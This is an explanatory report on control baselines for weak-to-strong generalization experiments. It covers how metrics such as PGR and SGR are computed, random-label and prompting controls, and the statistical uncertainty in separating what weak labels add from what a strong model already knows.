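# Control baselines for weak supervision: separating what the labels add from what the strong model already knows

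## What is weak supervision meant to add to a strong model?

Weak supervision means training an AI model on labels that are partly wrong. In AI safety research, the labels usually come from a person or a smaller model less capable than the one being trained. The trained model is sometimes more accurate than the source of its labels. It may have gained knowledge from the labels, used them to identify the right task, or gained almost nothing from them. Control baselines are comparison runs that help distinguish these cases. Each run leaves out the weak labels, or the information in them, and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

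### Pretraining, finetuning and labels

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In the first round of training, called pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Finetuning then continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Each of these examples often has a label, which is the answer the model is trained to give, such as "positive" for a film review or "correct" for a proposed answer to a science question. Labels that are in fact right are called gold labels.

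Training on labels assumes that whoever supplies them can tell right from wrong. Ansh notes in *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* that ordinary supervised learning relies heavily on labellers who are more capable than the model, and such labellers become harder to find as models improve. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of making a chatbot helpful, also depends on them. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot trains to score well with the reward model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a future model that writes a million lines of complicated code. A human rater could not reliably say whether the code follows the user's instructions or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026)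 uses nearly the same example, and by then models were already producing vast amounts of code.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on in 2023, so Burns and colleagues moved both sides down a step. A small model stands in for the human, and a much larger one for the superhuman system. They took pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, spanning seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, and worked with 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the human comparisons behind ChatGPT's reward models. On the language datasets every item became a yes-or-no question, with the two answers equally common, so that guessing scores 50%. For these the procedure runs as follows:

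1. The researchers split the training data in half and finetune a small model on the first half with gold labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The weak supervisor predicts answers for the second half, which it has not seen. Its predictions, kept as probabilities, are the weak labels.
3. The researchers finetune a large pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student.
4. They finetune the same large model on gold labels instead. Its score is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task.

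The split matters because a small model asked about its own training examples could partly repeat the gold labels back.

The researchers score every model against gold labels on a separate test set, and the summary figure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

PGR is 0 for a student no better than its supervisor and 1 for a student that matches the ceiling. In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor was AlexNet, an older classifier that was right on 56.6% of photographs. A classifier built on a far stronger vision model reached 74.9% with gold labels and 64.2% with AlexNet's labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between AlexNet and the ceiling, a PGR of about 0.42.

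On the language tasks, plain ("naive") finetuning of GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. In chess, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could pass 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, the task closest to how developers align chatbots, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

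Naive finetuning rewards the student for copying its supervisor, so it is not obvious that any of these numbers should be above zero. With unlimited data, a good enough copy would include all the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to the text of every question, which makes copying trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The gains therefore depend on the student not learning to reproduce all the errors in its training labels.

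Their best-known improvement, the auxiliary confidence loss, builds on this by training the student towards a blend of the weak label and the student's own current answer, rounded to yes or no. The student's own share of the blend rises during the first fifth of training, to 75% for the largest students, which lets a student keep a confident answer that the weak label contradicts. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The "about half" above comes from a pairing closer in size. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning.

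This result suggests why controls matter. The method that recovered the most relied less on the weak labels and more on what the student would have answered anyway. For the largest students, the weak label supplied only a quarter of the training target after the warm-up.

Anthropic's 2026 study still used this set-up. Its technical account, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reports that two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a chat-preference task and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then reached 0.97 within five days. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, who wrote the account, also ran the strong model with a well-tuned prompt and no training, which is one of the controls this report discusses.

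### Eliciting and teaching

Burns and colleagues expected a weak supervisor to draw out a strong model's knowledge rather than add to it. They reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether that code does what the user asked, so "we simply need the weak supervisor to elicit what the strong model already knows." *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post from the same team, describes the goal as drawing out the strong model's capabilities as if gold labels had been available. Its example is training a model to be truthful on questions that people can answer somewhat inaccurately, in the hope that it learns the concept "true" and applies it to questions they cannot answer. The post acknowledges that using the method where nobody can check the result involves a "leap of faith".

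A latent capability is something a model can do after light prompting or training that supplies no new task knowledge, whether or not it does so by default. Elicitation brings out a latent capability, while teaching creates one that was missing. It is hard to tell from scores which of the two has happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model can have the same score before training whether a capability is latent or absent, and that both elicitation and teaching can raise that score.

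One proposal uses bits to measure the difference between eliciting a capability and teaching a new one. It adds up how surprising each training label is to the model just before the model trains on it, then subtracts the finished model's total surprise on the same number of fresh examples. The remainder, called excess description length, estimates how much generalizable information the model took from the labels. *Bits That Count*, an empirical study using this measure, found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, in many cases a few bits from a single example. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limited the number of trainable parameters. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully finetuned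 one.

Both studies concern finetuning in general, not weak labels. But if one example can elicit a large part of a model's performance, a student's improvement after training on thousands of weak labels is poor evidence that it needed that many.

There is also some theory behind the elicitation picture. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) analyses a small two-layer network in which each task depends on one direction in a $d$-dimensional space. Pretraining has already narrowed the target direction down to a subspace of $s$ dimensions, without identifying it. The paper proves that training on a weak model's outputs then finds the direction in roughly $s^{3/2}$ steps, regardless of $d$. The proof assumes this narrowing, so it describes what elicitation would look like but doesn't establish whether GPT-4 works that way. The weak model's error also limits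 how close to the true direction the student is guaranteed to get. The result seems to explain how weak labels can pick out a partly located feature in few steps better than it explains why a student should beat its supervisor.

### Three things a set of labels might do

Labels can teach a model new knowledge. Suppose a firm sorts complaints by an internal code that appears nowhere in the pretraining data. The model can't work out what category 14 means from general ability alone, so it has to learn this from labelled cases or an explanation. Learning of this kind tends to take many examples. In one of Donoway and colleagues' toy models, a task consists of separate concepts, and the learner must see each at least once. With 100 equally common concepts, that takes about 520 randomly drawn examples on average.

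Labels can instead specify which task is wanted, out of the many the model can already perform. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct responses, including "4" and "a simple addition problem". One worked example is enough to show which kind of response the questioner wants. If a single example rules out all but one of 1,024 equally likely rules, it removes ten bits of uncertainty, even though a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit on average.

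Labels may instead only trigger the right format and behaviour. A pretrained model continues text, so it may answer a question with another question, or with a paragraph where the scoring program expects a single word. Finetuning on almost any data in the right format can fix this. Donoway and colleagues expect models to learn format early and fast, and they advise scoring only the answer itself, so that better formatting is not mistaken for greater capability.

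Experiments with in-context learning, where the labelled examples are in the prompt and the model's weights don't change, have partly separated these roles. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) gave models from three families a handful of labelled examples from 16 classification datasets, in three versions. The first used gold labels. The second used labels drawn at random from the correct set, so that "positive" and "negative", for example, still appeared but were unrelated to the reviews they labelled. The third consistently replaced each label word with an arbitrary symbol and removed hints about the task from the prompt, so that the model had to work out the mapping from the examples.

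With random labels, accuracy was above chance even for the smallest models (by around 10 points for the smallest GPT-3 model, given eight examples), and it hardly improved with model size or more examples. With arbitrary symbols, accuracy rose steeply with both, and at 16 examples the largest GPT-3 model did as well with symbols as with gold labels. Pan and colleagues call the ability measured with random labels task recognition and the ability measured with symbols task learning. They concede that the two abilities may not be fully distinct, since a model that seems to learn a new mapping could be matching it to a concept from pretraining.

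Specification and format are harder to separate. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues compared random labels from the correct set with random English words. For models that generate the label directly, using unrelated words lowered performance by 5 to 16 percentage points. Neither version showed which answer went with which input, so the difference came from seeing the possible answers. But from the labels "positive" and "negative", a model can infer both how to phrase its reply and that the task is probably sentiment classification.

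Burns and colleagues aimed to elicit what the strong model already knows, so weak labels that only specify the task would not count as a failure by their standard. But a simpler method, such as a sentence of instructions, might specify the task just as well. Labels that only set the output format are even easier to replace. Labels that teach the model something new are the hardest to replace, and the supervisor's mistakes matter most there, because the model has less knowledge of its own to counter them.

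PGR cannot distinguish these cases because its zero point is the weak supervisor's score. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, giving a PGR of 0.75. If the same strong model scores 74% with a good prompt and no labels, the labels have added one point. If it scores 50% without them, they have added 25 points. PGR is 0.75 either way, which is why some later work uses ratios that start from the strong model's own untrained score. The labels may have added little to some of the original results. Burns and colleagues found that prompting rivalled finetuning for their largest models on many tasks, and they warned that pretraining data probably contained questions much like those in some of their tests.

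Every control therefore estimates what the same model would have scored without the information in these labels. Controls remove that information in different ways, so their estimates can differ for the same student. Prompting removes both the labels and the training. Training on random labels keeps the questions, the answer format and the weight updates, and removes only the link between question and answer. Using a few gold labels replaces a large amount of doubtful information with a small amount of reliable information. If a student trained on weak labels beats its prompted score but only equals its score after training on random labels, the gain over prompting came from the training procedure, and the correctness of the weak labels had no measurable effect.

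## How can the contribution of weak labels be measured?

The natural way to measure what weak labels contribute is to subtract the strong model's score without them from its score after training on them. PGR subtracts the weak supervisor's score instead. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60%, the strong model 74% with a prompt and no training, and the strong student 76%, with a strong ceiling of 80%. The student has closed 16 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, for a PGR of 0.80. But the strong model was already 14 points ahead of the supervisor before training. Training on the weak labels added 2 points, a third of the 6 points between the prompted model and the ceiling.

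That third depends on how well the researchers prompted the model. Suppose they find a better way of using it without the weak labels, such as training it on its own most consistent answers, and it scores 77%. The student is now one point below a model that never saw the weak labels. That model is 3 points below the ceiling, so the share recovered is −1/3, while PGR is still 0.80.

| Starting point | Score | Student's gain | Gap to ceiling | Share recovered |
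|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% | 16 points | 20 points | 0.80 |
| Strong model, prompt only | 74% | 2 points | 6 points | 0.33 |
| Strong model, better label-free method | 77% | −1 point | 3 points | −0.33 |

Converting between these ratios is easy. If $p_0$ is the PGR of the label-free model itself, then

$$\text{share recovered from the label-free score} = \frac{\text{PGR} - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

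For the prompted model, $p_0$ is 14/20, or 0.70, and (0.80 − 0.70)/0.30 is again 0.33. A reader therefore learns little about the labels from a published PGR of 0.80 without knowing $p_0$. Wen and colleagues report the PGR of their prompted model alongside those of the trained models, so a reader can do this calculation.

In Burns and colleagues' chess experiments, some students of much weaker supervisors scored below the same model's zero-shot score, which is its score with no worked examples and no further training. The model could already propose reasonable moves because its pretraining data included chess games. Measured against the zero-shot score, some of the training on the smallest supervisors' labels did harm, although the near-zero PGR for those supervisors suggests that the labels had no effect.

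PGR can also understate the labels' contribution. Researchers usually finetune the supervisor for the task, so the strong model may score below it before training. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student at 60% can learn from a teacher at 70% and end at 75%. If the ceiling were 80%, PGR would be 0.50, but the student would have gained 15 of the 20 points between its starting score and the ceiling, or 0.75.

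### Starting from the untrained strong model

A ratio with the untrained model as its zero point appeared at about the same time as PGR, in work on a neighbouring problem. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked whether a model can learn to answer hard questions when people can only label easy ones reliably. They defined the supervision gap recovered (SGR) as

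$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. "Easy" is the score of a model fitted to easy labelled examples, "Hard" is the score of one fitted to hard labelled examples, and "Unsupervised" is the zero-shot score. SGR is 0% if fitting to easy examples does no better than zero-shot prompting, and 100% if it does as well as fitting to hard ones. Hase and colleagues deliberately chose the unsupervised score as the zero point, noting that this matters when an unsupervised strong model greatly outperforms a supervised weak one, as it did in their experiments.

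The researchers used four datasets: school science questions (ARC), high-school and college science and mathematics (a part of MMLU), yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts (StrategyQA), and arithmetic word problems (GSM8k). They separated easy questions from hard ones using measures such as school grade, expert rating and number of reasoning steps. Their main model was Llama-2-70b, a pretrained model from Meta. They fitted it by placing eight or ten examples in the prompt, by training a linear probe (a simple classifier on the model's frozen internal activations), and by finetuning a small set of added weights. With examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% on every dataset. It fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples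 recovered 57%.

Easy examples might have shown the model only the answer format. To test this, Hase and colleagues wrote prompts in the right format with trivial questions, such as what colour the sky is when it's sunny. Performance varied with the difficulty of the examples even though the format stayed the same. In three of four comparisons, the best ordinary prompt beat the others by a statistically significant margin. They concluded that format alone didn't explain the gains, and that easy examples drew out knowledge the model already had.

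Later work disputes how general the result is. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ranked the questions in six datasets by how thousands of language models had answered them, then divided each dataset into ten bands of difficulty. They finetuned models on one band at a time and subtracted the zero-shot score from the finetuned score on every other band. Most of the gains came when training and test questions were about equally difficult. When the difficulty differed widely, accuracy sometimes fell below zero-shot. Burns and colleagues saw something similar in chess. Finetuning on easy puzzles with gold labels raised the average score, but on hard puzzles the models did no better than zero-shot, or slightly worse.

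Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to human difficulty ratings, which correlate poorly with what is hard for models. Differences in training may matter too. Kordi and colleagues updated all the weights of instruction-tuned models, and their settings imply about 750 updates for one band of their largest dataset, compared with about a dozen in Hase and colleagues' finetuning runs. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that training on easy instances of a procedure helped with hard instances under every method tested except plain supervised finetuning. Easy labels may well elicit a capability that heavier finetuning on the same labels partly damages.

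In Hase and colleagues' main comparison, the training labels were correct and only the difficulty of the questions changed. Adapting their ratio to weak labels means replacing "Easy" with the student trained on weak labels and "Hard" with the strong ceiling. The questions can then stay the same while the accuracy of the labels changes. The adapted ratio is more likely to be negative, because wrong labels can teach a model to miss questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

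Other researchers have changed the starting point in different ways. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) finetunes the same strong model on a limited set of correctly labelled examples, then divides that baseline's error by the strong student's error. A value below 1 means that those examples alone would have been the better choice. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, the scale runs from zero-shot accuracy to the accuracy of a prompt with many gold-labelled examples. Prompts with randomly labelled examples covered 53–93% of that distance, so even a gain over zero-shot can come mostly from something other than correct labels.

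### Separating the procedure from the information in the labels

A random-label run helps to divide such a gain. The researchers repeat the student's training with labels that have no connection to the questions, which gives

$$\underbrace{\text{student} - \text{zero-shot}}_{\text{total gain}} = \underbrace{\text{random} - \text{zero-shot}}_{\text{procedure}} + \underbrace{\text{student} - \text{random}}_{\text{label information}}$$

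"Random" is the score after training on random labels. The procedure term covers the effects of training that don't depend on the labels, while the information term covers those that depend on which label went with which question. Shuffling the weak labels among the questions is one way to make the control, and it preserves the proportion of yes and no answers and the spread of the supervisor's confidence.

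In the opening example, the student gained 2 points over zero-shot. If the random-label run scores 75.5%, then 1.5 of those points came from the procedure and 0.5 from the information in the labels. If it scores 70%, the procedure lowered the score by 4 points and the information raised it by 6.

The two terms always sum to the total because the random-label score cancels out, but this doesn't show that they have separate causes. Training on random labels can do damage that training on the weak labels didn't. It penalises the model for being confidently right, and if it goes on long enough, the model may memorise the noise. The information term then includes the benefit of avoiding that damage, as well as anything the model learned from the weak labels. In the 70% case, some of the 6 points could come from avoiding the damage.

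Donoway and colleagues prove that, on average, a model absorbs no generalizable information from random labels. Their proof covers a task whose test labels are also random, so there is nothing to learn. A control run is tested on gold labels, and its score can still rise if the model learns the format or fall if it loses some of its earlier ability.

The effects can also depend on each other. Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot, 65% after random-label training, 55% with some weak labels in its prompt and no training, and 76% after training on the weak labels. Label information adds 5 points to the untrained model's score but 11 to the trained model's. A model that doesn't yet answer in the expected format may benefit little from knowing which answers are right until training fixes the format. Neither 5 nor 11 is the true contribution of the labels, because that contribution depends on whether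 the model has been trained. The random-label comparison gives the 11 points, which measure how much worse this training run would have been if its labels had meant nothing.

The information term is also a net figure. The student may learn something true from the correct weak labels and something false from the supervisor's systematic mistakes. A value near zero could mean that the labels had little effect, or that the benefit and the harm cancelled out.

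### Why the best label-free score should count

The score of a label-free control is a lower bound on how well the model can do without the weak labels. A low score may only mean that the prompt or training method was poor.

Zero-shot accuracy can fall far short of what a model can already do. In Hase and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of GSM8k problems zero-shot, even when prompted to reason step by step. With eight worked solutions in the prompt and no further training, it solved 56%. Eight problems are far too few to teach a model arithmetic, so Llama-2-70b must already have had most of the ability behind the 51-point gain. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) also reports a notably poor zero-shot result for this model and attributes it to capabilities that "have not been fully realized" before finetuning. If training on weak labels raised a student's accuracy from 4.8% to 50%,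 the student would seem to have learned mathematics from its supervisor, but the labels might have done little more than show it how to set out a solution.

Suppose that $L$ is the model's latent capability, $s$ is the student's score, and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ are the scores of several label-free controls. Every $b_i$ is at most $L$, apart from measurement error, so

$$s - L \;\le\; s - \max_i b_i$$

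The student's gain over the best control is an upper limit on how much it improved beyond its latent capability. Weaker controls give looser limits, and averaging them with the best one makes the labels appear more useful than they were. If a student beats a zero-shot prompt by 20 points and a better label-free method by 1 point, at most 1 point of its improvement could be new capability.

Recent studies tend to run several label-free controls. One Anthropic benchmark includes a zero-shot prompt, a prompt with randomly labelled examples, and a "bootstrapped" prompt in which the model labels examples for itself over several rounds. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) goes further and trains the model on labels that it generates itself and revises until they are consistent with one another. On several datasets, this gave about the same test accuracy as training on gold labels.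 Where that holds, comparing weak-label training with zero-shot prompting alone would wrongly suggest that the weak labels were necessary.

The argument applies only to controls that supply no new task knowledge. If someone tries fifty prompts and reports the best test score, that score is partly luck, so the prompt should be chosen using a separate set of questions. A student and a control that both score 77% overall may also be right about different questions, in which case the labels could have improved the model's answers to some questions and worsened its answers to as many others.

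### When the gap is too small to divide by

Dividing a gain by a small gap magnifies the gain's measurement error. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), a student of one weak model had an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009, the weak model scored 0.685, and the ceiling was 0.898. The gap was 0.213, so PGR was 0.421 ± 0.042. Its error was nearly five times the error in accuracy.

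Starting from the untrained strong model usually makes the estimated share less certain, because a good control leaves a smaller gap to divide by. In the opening example, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 6, and then to 3. On a test of 500 questions, a score of 76% has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Dividing that by the 6-point gap gives an error of about 0.32 on a share of 0.33, before counting uncertainty in the zero-shot score or the ceiling. Scoring all the models on the same questions reduces the error, because some of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out.

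Hase and colleagues' estimates vary widely in precision. With 95% confidence intervals, SGR was 0.96 ± 0.10 for ARC questions split by school grade (based on 1,588 hard questions), 0.97 ± 0.59 for MMLU, and 0.72 ± 0.93 for StrategyQA. The StrategyQA interval runs from below zero to well above one. The paper describes the results as statistically significant, but its p-value for both MMLU and StrategyQA is 0.079, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 70–100% range is therefore a range of point estimates, and only the ARC figures grouped by grade or by required cognitive skill are at all precise. When the researchers tested on StrategyQA questions of every difficulty, the sample grew from 427 to 2,290 questions and the estimate became 0.87 ± 0.32.

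The choice of test set also changes the end points. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compares a 500-question mathematics test with a 5,000-question version. The weak model scored 11.4% on the small test and 9.34% on the large one, while the ceiling was 19.6% on the small test and 20.12% on the large one. A student that scored 16% on both would have a PGR of 0.56 on the small test and 0.62 on the large one.

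The ratio has no useful meaning when the ceiling is barely above the baseline or falls below it. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with open models and left out four datasets on which supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the weak model beats the ceiling. The adapted ratio breaks down in the same way when a label-free control reaches the ceiling, and if the control beats the ceiling, a student that did worse than the control can get a positive score. Reporting the gain in percentage points, with its uncertainty, is safer, and the ratio should be added only where the gap is several times the error. The ceiling is also an estimate, and more gold data may raise it.

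### Matching the runs

Anything that differs between two runs can affect the gap in their results, so researchers need to keep everything except the weak labels as constant as they can. For prompts, it is fairer to put equal care into each one than to always use identical wording. Hase and colleagues used one prompt per dataset for nearly everything, but gave the untrained model a separate step-by-step prompt for GSM8k, where it had no examples to copy. The shared prompt would have put this control at a disadvantage.

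The amount of data is easier to hold constant. Hase and colleagues trained every probe and finetuned model on only 160 examples because hard questions were scarce and they needed most of them for testing. When Burns and colleagues compared difficulty levels, they cut their training sets to a common size so that any gain from harder examples could not be due to a larger training set. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trains all its methods on the same 83 unlabelled competition problems. It also reports each method's computing time and estimates uncertainty by paired resampling of questions.

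The comparison models should get any extra training stage that the student gets. In their reward-modelling experiment, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, ignoring which replies people preferred. They gave the ceiling model the same training, and PGR still rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Because this stage uses no preference labels, a label-free control would need it too. If the student stops training when its agreement with held-out weak labels peaks, a random-label run under the same rule will stop at an arbitrary point, because its agreement has no meaningful peak. Training both for the same number of updates gives a cleaner comparison.

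Tuning effort is harder to equalise and is often unequal in published comparisons. In Wen and colleagues' study, the nine AI agents had 800 hours in total and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, while the two researchers had a week. Part of the gap between the two groups' results may therefore reflect the search rather than the methods it found. Computation at test time also differed. One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, combined sixteen trained copies of the model and showed each copy every pair of replies in both orders. A prompted model's answers can also be averaged over both orders without using any labels.

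The control that most closely matches the student's run may not be the strongest one, so the choice depends on what is being measured. The effect of the information in the labels is best measured against a near-copy of the student's run with the labels shuffled, even if that control scores badly. To measure what the model could already do, the best control is the label-free method that scores highest, which may use a different prompt or far more computation. If a control with ten times the student's computing budget beats the student, the model already had the capability, but weak labels may still have brought it out with less computation.

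## How much of the gain can prompting alone recover?

Prompting is the easiest control to run because it needs no training. The researcher describes the task in the model's input and scores the answers. With the largest models in Burns and colleagues' study, a prompt with five correct examples performed nearly as well as finetuning on gold labels, which left little for weak labels to add. With smaller models, prompting recovered far less of the gain.

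### How to run a prompting control

SciQ, one of the datasets in that study, consists of science questions with proposed answers. For zero-shot prompting, Burns and colleagues told the model that a science question and an answer would follow, and that it should respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, so the researcher can compare only "1" and "0" and count the more probable one as the model's answer. If "1" has a probability of 3% and "0" has 2%, the answer is 1, even though the model would probably have written something else. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) does this with "Yes" and "No", and uses the difference between the two log-probabilities as a score for how likely a statement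 is to be true.

Comparing the probabilities a model gives to each answer doesn't penalise it for answering in the wrong format. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, instead let models write up to three tokens and matched the first word to a label. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, gave unusable answers to 12% of the film reviews in one dataset, and the accuracy figures leave those reviews out. When probabilities are compared, however, a model may give "Yes" a higher probability whatever the question. Calibration corrects for this, and in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) it generally improved the accuracy of few-shot prompting in two open models.

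A few-shot prompt adds worked examples before the test question. What the score measures depends on where their labels come from.

| Labels in the prompt | What the researcher needs | What the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| No examples (zero-shot) | A description of the task | The instruction only |
| Random | Unlabelled questions and the list of possible answers | The format, the answer words and typical questions |
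| Weak | A weak supervisor | The same, plus whatever a few weak labels convey |
| Gold | A few correct answers | The same, plus a few reliable labels |

Only the zero-shot and random-label prompts use no information from the weak labels. A weak-label prompt shows the model some of the weak labels without finetuning it, so comparing this prompt with the strong student shows what finetuning on the full set adds. Comparing the weak-label prompt with a random-label prompt shows whether the model can use the information in a few weak labels.

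That second comparison is not very sensitive. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a prompt with five of its labels contains 1.5 wrong ones on average, and a prompt with five random labels contains 2.5. The two prompts differ by only one correct label on average, whereas finetuning on thousands of weak labels can average out many of the supervisor's unsystematic mistakes. The full set of weak labels might therefore still be useful even if the two prompts score about the same.

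### Prompting and finetuning in the GPT-4 family

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven of their 22 language tasks. Four were about science, social situations or the content of a passage, and three were about moral judgements. Each task had one simple prompt. The researchers first used gold labels, both for finetuning and for the examples in a five-shot prompt.

Average accuracy with zero-shot and five-shot prompts was poor for most model sizes but rose steeply for the larger models. At the largest sizes, five-shot prompting was competitive with finetuning on many of the tasks, where five correct examples raised accuracy most of the way to the strong ceiling. Burns and colleagues concluded that eliciting the relevant knowledge from these models was relatively straightforward.

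They then replaced the gold labels in the prompt with the weak supervisor's. Accuracy fell, though less with stronger supervisors. Weak-label prompting did much worse than finetuning on weak labels for small students, but it matched or beat naive finetuning for the largest ones. Finetuning with the auxiliary confidence loss still generally did better than weak-label prompting.

For the largest models, naive finetuning on the full set of weak labels had little or no advantage over putting five of them in a prompt. Finetuning with the confidence loss did beat prompting, but this is weak evidence for the value of the labels, because the loss also trains the student towards its own answers. To find out how much the labels contributed, someone would have to run the same loss with labels that carry no information.

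The study also leaves the label-free score uncertain. Burns and colleagues plot their prompting results without listing the values, so readers can only estimate the PGR of the prompted model, $p_0$ in the previous section, from a graph. The five-shot prompts that nearly reached the ceiling used gold labels, and Burns and colleagues did not test five-shot prompts with random labels, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over zero-shot came from correct answers and how much from seeing the format. More careful prompts might also have raised the zero-shot score.

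### Do the examples need correct labels?

The best-known test of random labels in a prompt is *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. Min, Lyu and colleagues used six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. They ran each model with a "direct" method, which compares the probabilities of the labels given the question, and a "channel" method, which compares the probability of the question given each label. The full test covered 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples in each prompt and five random selections of examples. They tested the two largest models on only six datasets, with three selections.

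Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points in nearly all models. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice. Even prompts in which every label was wrong usually kept most of the improvement over zero-shot. With GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, such prompts kept 97% of that improvement on multiple-choice tasks but lowered classification scores by nearly 10 points.

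The examples helped in other ways. Replacing the example questions with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the affected models. Removing the labels from the examples returned performance to about the zero-shot level or below. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit advertising, found the same with a Mistral model, which did worse with 32 unlabelled examples than with none. A prompting control therefore needs to include labels, even if they are random.

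Min, Lyu and colleagues concluded that the zero-shot baseline was "significantly higher than previously thought", because anyone with unlabelled questions can attach random labels to them and use them in a prompt. The 53–93% range for random-label prompts in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* supports this. If a study reports only a plain zero-shot score, its label-free control is probably too weak.

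However, the average drop can be small even when the drop on some datasets is large. On a financial news dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points. Several models using the direct method were no better than guessing on many classification datasets even with gold labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* examined both problems on 17 classification datasets with two open models, GPT-J and the larger GPT-NeoX. The researchers varied the share of correct labels in the prompt and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy. In their main setting, accuracy fell by 0.309 percentage points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. On a yes-or-no task, replacing gold labels with random ones makes half of them wrong, which corresponds to a drop of about 15 points on that line. This estimate is interpolated, and it may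 be too high because prompts with mostly wrong labels may make the line steeper.

The slope varied widely across datasets, and was slightly negative for some and 0.815 for a hate-speech dataset. It tended to be low where the model could hardly do the task. It was also lower with the channel method, calibration and more detailed task descriptions, and it rose with the number of examples. Part of the disagreement with Min, Lyu and colleagues therefore comes from how each group prompted its models. Some of the sensitivity also came from unbalanced datasets, where changing the labels changes how often each answer appears. With balanced examples, the average slope on those datasets was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189 for GPT-NeoX.

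The same paper defines a ratio that fits the earlier division of a gain into procedure and label information:

$$\text{GLER} = \frac{\text{gold} - \text{random}}{\text{gold} - \text{zero-shot}}$$

The ground-truth label effect ratio (GLER) is the share of the few-shot gain that depends on correct labels. If zero-shot prompting scores 60%, random labels 70% and gold labels 75%, GLER is 5/15, or one third. The researchers limit it to values between 0 and 1, which hides cases where random labels lower a model's score below its zero-shot level and the ratio would otherwise exceed 1.

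Labels in the prompt seem to influence larger models more. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 examples per class, swapped a growing share of the labels (such as "positive" and "negative" for reviews), and scored the models against the true answers. Small models barely changed their answers. With every label swapped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below chance, so it had mostly adopted the reversed rule. Finetuning Google's PaLM to follow instructions weakened this effect. Without that finetuning, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but the finetuned versions never fell clearly below chance.

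Swapped labels are a harsher test than random ones because they follow a consistent wrong rule, but random labels may still reduce the accuracy of a model that relies heavily on the labels in its prompt. A random-label prompt could then be a worse control than a zero-shot prompt for the large models that matter most in weak-to-strong experiments. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also found that swapping labels usually made performance significantly worse in the open LLaMA and Falcon models.

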